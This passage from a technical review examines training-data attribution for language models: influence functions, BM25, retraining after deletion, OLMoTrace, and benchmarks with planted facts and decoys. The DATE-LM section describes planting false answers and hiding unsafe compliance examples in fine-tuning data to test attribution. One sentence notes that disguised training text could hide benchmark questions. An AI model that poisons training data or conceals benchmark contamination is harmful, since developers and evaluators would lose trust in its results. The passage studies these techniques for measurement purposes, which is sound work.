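K-FAC, which corrects most fully for curvature, did best on all four grammatical forms, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain cosine similarity between gradients usually did worst, but it beat TrackStar on question word order by 37% to 15%.

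BM25's perfect score on reflexives is weak evidence of dependence, because BM25 and the filter applied almost the same rule. The filter deleted any sentence containing a word such as "himself". When BM25 compares the two test sentences, the words they share largely cancel, so it prefers training sentences that contain "himself" and not "herself". BM25's score on question word order is harder to interpret. "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" contain the same words, so BM25 should have no basis for preferring any training sentence.

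The influence methods' results on reflexives are also hard to read as evidence of dependence. When the model was trained on only 68 million tokens, deleting the reflexives *raised* its accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, so there is no sign that it had learned the form from those sentences. Yet the methods' precision on reflexives was higher for the models trained on little data than for the largest one, even though the reflexive sentences seemed to matter less to the models trained on little data.

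Sindlinger and colleagues more directly compared precision on questions that depended on the filtered sentences with precision on questions the model had not learned. A method that tracked dependence should be much more precise on the first kind. Precision was nearly always higher there, but the gap was small for reflexives and question word order. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found for the largest model, 96% contained the same pronoun as the test sentence, so some of its success probably came from matching the word.

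The sentences that the methods found instead of the filtered ones were often still relevant, but less directly. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help the model associate boys with masculine pronouns. For negative polarity items, some of the top-ranked sentences contained only a negation or only a polarity item.

Facts gave the weakest results. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named both entities, while 66% named just one. Most of the rest either named neither entity or matched only the wording of the relation, such as a sentence about another country's capital. Even a precision of 26% is far above chance, because the sentences the filter deleted for all the facts combined made up only 1.2% of the corpus.

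However, the test made finding facts easier than it would be in practice. For each fact, the researchers ranked all the sentences they had filtered out against a fixed sample of five million others, about one in 39 of the sentences left in the Wikipedia corpus. A search of the full corpus would have ranked them against many more sentences, so precision would probably have been lower. The grammatical tests don't have this problem because their samples kept the original proportions.

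The test was too strict in another respect, because it counted sentences naming only one entity as misses even when the filter had deleted them. The influence method may have been right to rank those sentences highly if their removal was part of the reason the second model lost the fact.

### Learning a form from related forms

A sentence that doesn't contain a grammatical form can still help a model learn that form. Linguists call this *indirect evidence*. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural noun instead of the usual singular. They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words that contained 2,448 examples of the construction, and tested whether the models preferred a correct phrase to four corrupted versions.

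Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Models trained without the examples the filter found still passed 47%. A simple model based on sequences of up to four words scored zero even when trained on the full corpus, so ordinary statistics about neighbouring words cannot explain the result.

Misra and Mahowald guessed which other phrases might be responsible, deleted those too, and retrained. Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look almost identical to the construction, but deleting them made hardly any difference. Deleting sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "Five miles is a long way to go", made the models clearly worse at the construction, and so did deleting phrases like "a few days". These groups were three to four times as large as the group of near-identical phrases, but size alone cannot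 explain the effect, since deleting a much larger random set did less damage.

This is strong evidence against using surface resemblance to judge what a model learned from, but finding it depended on the researchers guessing correctly. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for indirect evidence without such guesses. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, with a filter for direct examples of each.

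For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over altered ones. They set aside the direct examples, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model without them. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the 60,000 non-direct sentences that BM25 ranked highest. They used one set of test pairs to choose the sentences and another to measure the effect.

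Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing the matched random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. These are some of the results, averaged over the five models.

| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Matched random | BM25's choices | Influential sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular and plural verbs ("The woman cleans") | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
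| The same, with a relative clause before the verb | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

The text BM25 selected shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences, but removing it usually changed accuracy very little. This is good evidence that the influence scores reflect something other than shared words.

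Lost knowledge alone can't explain the largest drops, because each test has two options and a model that had simply lost its knowledge would score about 50%. A model that scores 6.3% systematically favours the wrong sentence. The removal took away sentences that favoured the correct option and left those that favoured the wrong one, so it may have reversed a weak preference. The largest drops generally came from phenomena that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the effect there may concern the templates that generated the test sentences. Splitting the pairs doesn't rule this out, because the pairs used to measure accuracy came from the same templates as the pairs used to choose which sentences to remove. The smaller drops on well-learned phenomena are more convincing.

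### Shared structure and shared words

Dai and colleagues described the influential sentences by splitting each filter for direct examples into its structural conditions. One phenomenon involves sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where the pronoun must agree with "adults", not "Victoria". A direct example needs a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" meets only the first of these two conditions, because its subject contains no relative clause. This sentence was among the influential ones for all five models.

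For the eleven phenomena that allowed a useful comparison, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random sentences. Their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences, with average BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times those of the random sentences. For nine of the eleven phenomena, the influential sentences also met more of the structural conditions than the sentences selected using BM25.

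Structure might still be part of a style. Questions, for example, are more common in dialogue than in encyclopedia articles, and the random group was matched only for length and word frequency. But if the influential sentences simply came from a useful genre, removing them should have lowered accuracy on many phenomena at once. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by a median of 0.3. The main exceptions were phenomena learned from some of the same evidence, such as "this sketch" and "this lucky guy", where removing the influential sentences for either lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

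Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples for the five phenomena that had enough of them, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less, because the researchers chose them at random but chose the most influential indirect examples they could find. For one phenomenon, the sample covered only 13% of the direct examples, so the model still had plenty to learn from.

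Direct examples made up less than 35% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for every phenomenon, but many phenomena had too few direct examples to fill a list that long. Direct examples made up 90% of the 100 most influential sentences for "there" with a quantifier and 71% for one kind of verb agreement, but only 1.4% for the reflexives in the "Victoria" example. A short list of sources may therefore look very different from a long one.

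*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that removing direct examples had no consistent effect across two kinds of neural network, and sometimes led to an apparent improvement. One proposed explanation is that the direct examples were complex sentences, so deleting them left a corpus that was easier to learn from.

### Data that teach a pattern or a prior

Park and colleagues' example of the word "Bulgarian" raised a third possibility besides the true source and a stylistic match, and these experiments support it. The influential data may teach a related pattern or a *prior*, meaning a general expectation about which answers are likely. Such data need not state the fact or read like the output.

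In the invented removal experiment with the newspapers, a model trained on neither article still mentioned the cracks with a probability of 0.08. It could have learned from articles about other bridges that bridges often close because of cracks. An influence method that ranked one of those articles highly could be right that the output depended on it, but the article would be useless for checking the answer because it didn't mention the harbour bridge.

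A prior might also explain why most of the top-ranked sentences for facts named only one entity. A model trained on thousands of mentions of "Paris" may choose it from a list of cities without having learned much about France. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain the model without these sentences, so their results alone cannot show that the sentences affected its answers.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, offer some support using larger models, the 1B and 7B parameter versions of OLMo 2. They found facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of training, replaced some of the documents in that stretch, and reran it. They repeated each run five times.

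Replacing all the documents that named both entities lowered accuracy on the facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either entity stopped the models from learning the facts. In both experiments, accuracy on other facts barely changed.

So documents that name both entities cannot explain everything the models learned during that part of training. The models may have drawn on documents from earlier in training, or combined several documents that each gave part of the fact. The larger replacement was also drastic, affecting 17% to 44% of documents. If a name no longer appears in the training data, a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with a prior.

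Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on gender stereotypes shows more clearly that a model can learn an expectation from data. The models linked a pronoun to a profession more easily when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions, whether or not the pronoun referred to the person with that job, and the bias shrank in both models. A model could learn to expect developers to be men without any document stating that they usually are.

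Shared vocabulary was a better guide to which text mattered in these experiments than in the grammatical ones. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25 ranked highly for three sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 13 to 42 percentage points. The drop was larger in every case than when they chose the documents with a text-embedding method. A plausible reason is that a fact usually comes with particular names and terms, while a grammatical form can occur with almost any words. BM25's failure to find the sentences that mattered for grammar therefore shouldn't be generalised to facts.

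Indirect evidence also makes it too easy to excuse a bad attribution, because with some imagination one can find a related pattern in almost any sentence. Dai and colleagues argue that grammar is a good testing ground because linguistic theory gives independent reasons to expect certain sentences to matter. Most facts have no comparable theory, so if a tool attributes a fact to an article that doesn't state it, one needs a removal test with a matched control to tell whether the model learned something from the article or the attribution is wrong.

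### Leaks in the filters

All these conclusions depend on how well the filters work. Sindlinger and colleagues checked two of their filters by hand, using 100 candidate sentences for each. The filter for "there" with a quantifier caught 78% of the true examples, and 93% of what it caught was correct. For the question word order filter, both figures were 62%. The missed examples could explain why accuracy on "there" sentences was still 91.3% after filtering, although the researchers also suspect that this form is easy to learn.

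Filter errors also distort precision. If an influence method highly ranks a true example that the filter missed, the example counts as a mistake. If the filter deleted an irrelevant sentence, ranking that sentence highly counts as a success. With a filter as inaccurate as the one for question word order, a measured precision of 50% could be much too low or much too high.

In Dai and colleagues' study, a leak would make direct evidence look indirect, and they did not check a sample by hand. Some of their filters also deleted a construction only when it contained words from the test. One influential sentence for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun contains "those products", an ordinary example of the form. It counted as indirect because "products" wasn't on the list of test words. So for the phenomena with word lists, some of what they call indirect evidence is the same form with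 different words.

Misra and Mahowald directly tested the effect of leaks, the examples their filter missed. The filter found 17 of 18 examples in a final hand-checked sample, so it might have missed some in the corpus. To see whether 300 leftover examples could teach a model a new form, they replaced 300 of the original examples with a scrambled form, such as "a five beautiful days". The results barely changed, so leaks are unlikely to explain how their models learned "a beautiful five days" without direct examples. This finding covers only one construction and one fairly accurate filter.

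### Facts that survive, and results from one seed

The Wikipedia model in Sindlinger and colleagues' study had learned 659 of the facts considered. The second model, trained on the filtered corpus, still knew 398 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences stating these facts because they used an unexpected name for an entity. The model could also have inferred a fact from others or guessed it from a prior. The test therefore covers only the 261 facts that the second model did not know, and these may not be typical. Facts that the first model had learned from many different sentences would be the most likely to survive filtering, so the results provide little evidence about attribution for well-known facts.

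Even some of the 261 may have disappeared by chance. The second model also learned 158 facts that the first had not. The researchers suggest that filtering made some questions easier, since removing mentions of Warsaw makes it a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But two models trained on identical data in a different order would also differ in which facts they learned, and on average each would learn as many that the other missed. If most of the 158 arose this way, a similar number of the 261 probably did too. Precision would then be measured partly on questions that never depended on the filtered sentences.

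The grammatical results are less likely to be due to chance. For negative polarity items, filtering turned 33 correct answers into wrong ones and only one wrong answer into a correct one. For "there" with a quantifier, the figures were 69 and one. For reflexives, they were 354 and 103, so chance could have played a larger part.

Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each training set size and shuffled the data separately for the full and filtered models, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Dai and colleagues used five starting points and compared each retrained model with an original that had the same starting parameters and data order. Their finding that influential sentences matter more than random ones is therefore much less likely to be due to random variation in training.

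It is unclear whether the proportions carry over to large models, because the models in the two influence studies had at most 356 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models' most influential texts shared fewer words with the output, which suggests that related patterns could matter more at scale. But larger models also learn more facts from few examples, which might make direct sources easier to isolate. Nadkarni and colleagues show that the gap left by direct sources persists at seven billion parameters, but they did not test whether influence functions could find what fills it.

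## Tests with deleted originals, planted facts and look-alike documents

A model can learn a grammatical form from thousands of different sentences, so it is hard to say which one an attribution tool should identify. Exact wording seems easier to trace. If an output repeats a long, unusual sentence from a training document, that document looks like the source. Researchers can check by deleting it, retraining the model and seeing whether the model still produces the sentence. They can also create a known source by planting a false fact in the training data, or test a tool with documents that look like the source but lack the answer.

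### Finding exact wording in trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all of it in a few seconds. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system processes a model's answer in five steps.

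1. Find every stretch of the answer, or *span*, that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching span. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the spans with the least common wording. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 spans.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
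4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query, and colour them by relevance.

The first step is the hard one, because an answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 possible spans. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there. For each starting point in the answer, the system looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this list. The longest match in the training data must be right next to that place, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with a missing word are next to where it would go. So the system needs only one lookup per starting point, and it can run all the lookups at once. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took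 4.46 seconds on average.

The second step multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products. Eight tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁶. Four tokens that each occur once in 100,000 give 10⁻²⁰, so the system would select the shorter span first. When Liu, Blanton and colleagues tried keeping the longest spans instead, the documents they retrieved were less relevant.

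OLMoTrace is presented as a way to explore where a model may have learned certain sequences of words. The paper warns users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. Elsewhere it makes a slightly stronger claim, that shared wording is a heuristic for finding documents that are likely to be influential. But the evaluation measured the documents' relevance, not their influence. In the final version, GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

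One of their examples shows why the warning is needed. OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system displayed ten training documents with the same wording. Anyone can check the claim against these documents, but the model very probably did not need any particular one of them. If more than ten documents contained the phrase, the ten displayed were selected at random.

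Like BM25, the search never uses the model, so a sensible control would be to run it on a human-written article about the same topic, published after training ended. If about as much of that article matched, the matches in the model's answer would mostly reflect how people usually write about the topic.

### Deleting text that a model can recite

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when the matching text is removed from the training data. They trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences.

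The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch. It could still complete up to about 40% of them word for word, and the share was fairly stable across model sizes. A search of the original corpus would have found the sequences that the new model completed, but deleting those copies did not stop the model from reciting them.

Models can complete deleted texts mostly because the corpus still contains nearly identical ones. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched for close matches to a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates for every one. Many of the sequences came from web templates. One genealogy site uses the same questions about the origins and crest of every family, changing only the surname, so a model trained on the page for the Ragsdales can complete the page for the McSweeneys. A filter for exact copies misses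 near-duplicates like these.

Stricter filters deleted any passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences, to catch partial copies such as a famous quotation that appears in many articles. When the filter deleted every passage that shared five tokens in a row, the new model could complete only about 1% of the sequences. Many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data could often complete the remaining sequences too, which suggests that they were predictable. The researchers found no sequence that a model seemed to have reinvented creatively.

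The 1% figure needs some caution because the five-token filter deleted about 31% of the corpus, and losing so much other text might have caused some of the drop. The ten-token filter deleted less than 2%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match version with a newer model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. They chose 1,000 sequences that an existing OLMo model could recite, and replaced every piece of training text that contained one. The new model still completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the supplement. Both figures are well above the original 40%. Many of the texts that the existing model could recite were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, which may partly explain the result.

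They call this a conceptual replication, meaning it tests the same finding without copying every detail. It was one of ten experiments they ran inside a single training run. They made sure none of the other nine put the deleted sequences back, but their general test for interference between experiments wasn't suitable for this one.

Their results also suggest that the sequences a model *stopped* completing are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. The existing OLMo model had seen all the sequences, yet it completed different numbers of them at different points in training, and the most at the checkpoint the researchers had used to choose them. Another model trained on the full data would probably also have failed to complete some of the sequences that models stopped completing in either study.

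### Training on a text in disguise

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to make a model recite a text that its training data never contained. They picked three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original, and fine-tuned existing models on these versions.

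Replacing tokens at random worked best. One version might read "the harbour ▢ will close for ▢ months" and another "the ▢ bridge will ▢ for eight ▢", where each ▢ is a random token. Together, the versions contain the whole text. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original when half the tokens in every version were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, because a model splits "tHe HarBOur" into different tokens from "the harbour". Cutting the text into overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and worked for only some models when they were 100 tokens long. Larger models generally did better with all three methods.

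A search for matching spans would find little or nothing in such a dataset, even though the output depends on the original text, which was needed to make the altered versions. This could help a dishonest developer hide benchmark questions in the training data, for instance. It is less of a worry for ordinary attributions, since the researchers failed to get the same effect with naturally occurring text.

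### What an exact match still establishes

A match from OLMoTrace proves that the words are in the training data. If the match is also long and unusual, it is strong evidence that the model learned the wording from some copy of the text, but it doesn't show which one. If the model recited fifty tokens of newspaper B's article on the bridge, the developer probably trained on that article, a syndicated version or some long excerpts. Deleting the page on B's own site from the training data might therefore not change the output.

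When the training data is secret, testing whether a model can recite a text is a kind of membership inference. The main alternative explanation for a match is that the text was predictable. A simple check is to give the same opening to other models that could not have seen the text. If one of them also completes it, the match is weak evidence of where the words came from. If several fail, the first model's training data most likely contained a copy or near-copy.

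An exact match also shows only shared wording, so it could trace a sentence about "bosses" to B and miss that the model had learned about the cracks from A.

### Planting false answers

Planted facts avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know which documents introduced them. For a benchmark in *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) took short factual questions whose answers were among 20 chosen entities, such as Microsoft or Italy, and changed half of each entity's training examples to give the same wrong answer. One example stated that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. They then fine-tuned three models on a mix of 5,473 altered, correct and unrelated examples.

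The planting worked best on the largest model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. That model gave the planted kind of wrong answer to 43.6% of new questions, compared with 1.9% without the planted examples. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered in this wrong way every time. They then tested whether each attribution method could find the planted examples responsible. They removed each method's ten top-ranked examples per entity, retrained the model and counted how many of the wrong answers remained.

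| Method | Share of planted examples found in the top 50 (Llama 8B) | Wrong answers left, Pythia 1B | Wrong answers left, Llama 1B | Wrong answers left, Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 31.3% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 62.5% | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 22.6% | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 62.6% | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
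| LESS (also based on gradient similarity) | 49.1% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | – | 15.5% | 19.4% | – |
| EK-FAC | – | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

Gradient cosine has the best overall record, with a striking result on the largest model. But on Llama 8B, the gradient dot product did worse than both baselines at finding the planted examples and at removing the ones that mattered. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines is therefore too strong.

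The removal results are also hard to interpret without a control. By design, the original models gave the planted answer to every test question. Each entity had about 60 planted examples on average, so removing ten left about 50 in place. Even so, removing the ten that BM25 chose eliminated nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers on Llama 8B. Many of those answers were probably fragile and would have changed in any retrained model, since BM25 is unlikely to have happened to pick the few examples that caused most of them. The comparison did not include removing examples at random or retraining on the full data, so it can't show how many wrong answers would have changed anyway.

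The comparison between methods is more informative, but it seems to rest on one retrained model per method, with each question asked five times. On Llama 8B, gradient cosine and representation similarity found almost exactly the same share of planted examples. Yet after retraining without the examples each method found, 1.0% of answers were still wrong for gradient cosine and 20.2% for representation similarity. Either gradient cosine found the planted examples that mattered most, or its retrained model did better by chance. On Pythia, gradient cosine found noticeably more planted examples than representation similarity, but the two removals had nearly the same effect.

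One of the wrong answers that the methods had to trace was that Pietro Ferrero, who founded an Italian chocolate company, died in Canada. No training example needed to state this, because the model had learned to say "Canada" where "Italy" was correct from examples about cheese and other things. The test is therefore closer to tracing a learned substitution than to finding the document that states a fact. This makes it a good test of dependence, because the true sources don't support the output. However, BM25 still usually ranked a planted example at or near the top, probably because the output and the example shared the same wrong answer.

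Jiao and colleagues ran the same comparison on an older benchmark, in which ten training examples state each fact in similar words. On Llama 8B, BM25 found 86.6% of those examples in its top 50 and LESS only 3.6%. But after they removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model answered 29.3% of the questions correctly without LESS's choices and 39.3% without BM25's. Park and colleagues found the same reversal with TRAK. LESS may have found the examples that the model really used, or it may have found examples that taught the format of the questions, whose removal would lower accuracy on every fact. Again, there was no matched control to separate these explanations.

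### Look-alikes with safe answers

Another part of *DATE-LM* adds look-alikes to the training data. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples, in which an assistant complies with a harmful request, among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, they added 66 to 121 look-alikes, in which the assistant refuses such a request. A good method should still rank the unsafe examples first.

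The scores run from near 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. On Llama 8B, the refusals lowered the score for representation similarity from 0.989 to 0.585 and the score for LESS from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to stylistic similarity, but the topic of the requests may be just as important. A refusal to explain how to oppress women differs a lot in style from a numbered plan for spreading genocide denial, yet both respond to requests for help with something terrible. The result shows that a near-perfect score can come from recognising a type of conversation. The same doubt applied to representation similarity in the harmful-data test by Li and colleagues.

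WildGuard is a blind baseline, because it recognises harmful content without using the fine-tuned models. In the version without refusals, removing the 30 examples chosen by LESS and retraining made Llama 8B safer than removing the 30 chosen by WildGuard, on all three sets of prompts. But these differences may also be partly noise. On one set, the model gave the most harmful kind of response to 40.7% of prompts after training on all 97 unsafe examples, 32.0% after training on none of them, and 22.7% after LESS's removal, which left at least 67. Training on 67 unsafe examples is unlikely to make the model safer than training on none, so the results probably vary by several points between training runs.

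### Invented articles and their decoys

FakeWiki, the benchmark in *DataDignity* (May 2026), takes look-alikes further by giving each source its own decoy. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist. After removing near-duplicates and any title that might be real, the researchers had 3,537 articles. They wrote five questions for each, with answers of at most five words. They then made three kinds of variant:

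- a paraphrase, which states the same facts in different words
- a disguised version, which hides the answers in an article about something unrelated, for instance in a footnote or a caption
- a decoy, which keeps the article's topic, name, style and most of its wording, but changes or deletes whatever is needed to answer the questions.

They continued training nine open models on this material without the questions, then asked them the questions. An attribution method receives the model's response, and usually the question, and ranks all the candidate documents. It succeeds if the top ten include the original article, its paraphrase or its disguised version, but not if they include only the decoy.

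The researchers compared eleven text-search methods with a ranker they trained for the task. The ranker is a small neural network that converts responses and documents into lists of numbers. It learns to place each response close to its source and far from decoys and other wrong documents. They trained it on responses about 80% of the articles and tested it on responses about the other 20%. A third approach, SteerFuse, combines text search with the model's internal activations and needs no such training.

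| How the question was asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| After irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly, for example as a riddle | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the nine models. The first column favours text search, because it uses whichever of the eleven methods did best for each model and type of question. The ranker also had an advantage, because it learned from thousands of responses with known sources, which somebody investigating a real corpus would rarely have.

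Plain text search can also do better than the average suggests. On plain questions to TinyLlama, where the gap was smallest, a standard text embedding of the question and answer found the source 77.1% of the time, against 78.2% for the ranker. When the researchers tried different inputs to the ranker, text embeddings alone worked best on plain questions. The model's internal representations helped most when key words had been replaced.

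Even then, the representations aren't necessarily evidence of what the model learned in training. They describe how the model processes a response and a document, and a model that had never trained on FakeWiki would also process related texts in similar ways. One could test this by computing the same representations with the model from before the extra training. If the ranker did just as well, it would be relying only on the model's general ability to process related texts in similar ways.

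### Whether the models had trained on the decoys

Interpreting a high score for a decoy requires knowing whether the model trained on that decoy. The paper never states this directly, but its definitions imply that the models did train on the decoys. It describes the training text as the original articles and "constructed variants", and it lists decoys as one of the three families of variants. It also defines the candidate documents, which include the decoys, as a corpus that the target model has trained on.

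If so, a model could have learned from the decoys. A decoy about an invented bridge would repeat the bridge's name and much of the source's wording, which might help the model connect the question to the right topic. The decoy can't supply the deleted answer, but it could still have influenced the output, so ranking it highly could be correct. The benchmark counts a high ranking as a mistake because the decoy doesn't support the answer.

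The other variants make dependence even harder to judge. As with the two newspapers, the original, the paraphrase and the disguised version all state the answer, and the models apparently trained on all three. But the answer key lists all three versions as correct, so a method can succeed by finding the one that most resembles the response, without ever finding the disguised one.

The researchers also did not retrain any model with a source removed. The key depends only on which article a question was written from, so it would be the same if a model had learned the answer entirely from the paraphrase or had guessed it. *DataDignity* describes a high rank as evidence of support within the candidate documents and "not a definitive causal claim". The score of 52.2 therefore measures success at finding documents that contain the answer, in a setting where ordinary search often fails.

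Even as a test of support, the top-ten score is lenient, because a method could rank the decoy first every time and still get a perfect score, as long as the source was also in the top ten. On plain questions to Llama 8B, the ranker placed a correct document in the top ten 76.7% of the time but first only 56.2% of the time. A more direct measure would be how often a source outranks its own decoy.

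The trained ranker may also have learned a shortcut, which is to recognise signs of editing. A language model made every decoy by deleting facts from an existing article, which could leave traces such as vague phrases where a date used to be. The ranker was trained on thousands of these decoys, all labelled as wrong.

### A decoy test that separates style from source

In a better test, the output would match the style of one document but come from another. The test would also include a document that supports the output but was never in the training data.

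1. Invent a few hundred facts, such as the reason for closing a bridge that doesn't exist, and check that the model can't already guess them.
2. For each fact, write two reports in the plain style of a local newspaper. Both state the fact, in different words. Toss a coin to decide which one to train on, and hold back the other.
3. Write a decoy about the same bridge in the style of a tabloid. It should name the bridge equally often and be equally long, but leave out the reason. Use the same writer or language model for all three documents, so that traces of editing don't give the decoy away.
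4. Train the model on the chosen reports, the decoys and a large tabloid archive.
5. Ask about each bridge in a way that gets a tabloid-style answer, and keep the answers that give the right reason.
6. Have the attribution tool rank the three documents for each answer, and do the same with BM25 and a text embedding.

| Document that usually ranks first | What the tool is probably responding to |
| --- | --- |
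| The decoy | style |
| Either report, about equally often | support |
| The report used in training | a trace of training |

The coin toss lets us calculate exactly how often a method would succeed by chance. A method that sees only the texts should prefer the report used in training for about half of the facts. With 200 facts, it would do so for 115 or more only about 2% of the time.

An influence function might reasonably score the two reports the same, since the model could learn the fact from either. So for some of the facts, one should also retrain the model without the chosen report, and separately without the decoy, using several seeds. If the reason disappears from the answers only when the chosen report is removed, the answers depended on that report, and a tool that ranked the decoy first picked the wrong document.

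## Separating a work's influence from its style in images and music

An answer about the harbour bridge contains a fact, so an investigator can check which documents state it. A generated song or painting usually contains no such fact, and its style may be most of what the user wanted, so a recognisable style can easily be mistaken for proof of provenance. Attribution may also determine payment, since researchers and authors' societies have proposed paying artists according to how much their works influenced each output.

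A training track may get a high influence score for a generated song because it influenced that song in particular, or because it influenced every song in the same style or everything the model produces.

### Splitting a score into three parts

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities for music generators. Earlier researchers noticed that a few training items often get some of the highest attribution scores for almost every output. If a company based royalties on these scores, the owners of those items would be paid whatever users asked for. Their method needs scores for many outputs and has four steps.

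1. For each output, subtract the average score over all training items and divide by the standard deviation. Outputs with unusually large scores then no longer dominate.
2. Average each training item's standardised scores over all outputs. This is its *global* influence.
3. Subtract the global part, and cluster the outputs whose remaining scores follow similar patterns. A training item's average within a cluster is its *group* influence on that cluster.
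4. Subtract the group part too. What remains is the item's *specific* influence on one output.

Suppose a model has generated four songs, and the method puts songs 1 and 2 in one cluster and songs 3 and 4 in another. These are invented standardised scores for three of the many training tracks.

| Training track | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Average (global) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
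| Stadium anthem | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fiddle reel | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harp lullaby | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the reel's global average of 1.5 leaves 1.1 for song 1 and 0.9 for song 2. The average of these, 1.0, is the reel's group influence on that cluster. Subtracting it from 1.1 leaves 0.1, the reel's specific influence on song 1. The same steps split all three scores for song 1 into global, group and specific parts.

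| Training track | Score for song 1 | Global | Group | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stadium anthem | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fiddle reel | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Harp lullaby | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The anthem has the highest score for song 1, but it scores about as high for every other song. The lullaby has the lowest score of the three, but by far the largest influence specific to song 1.

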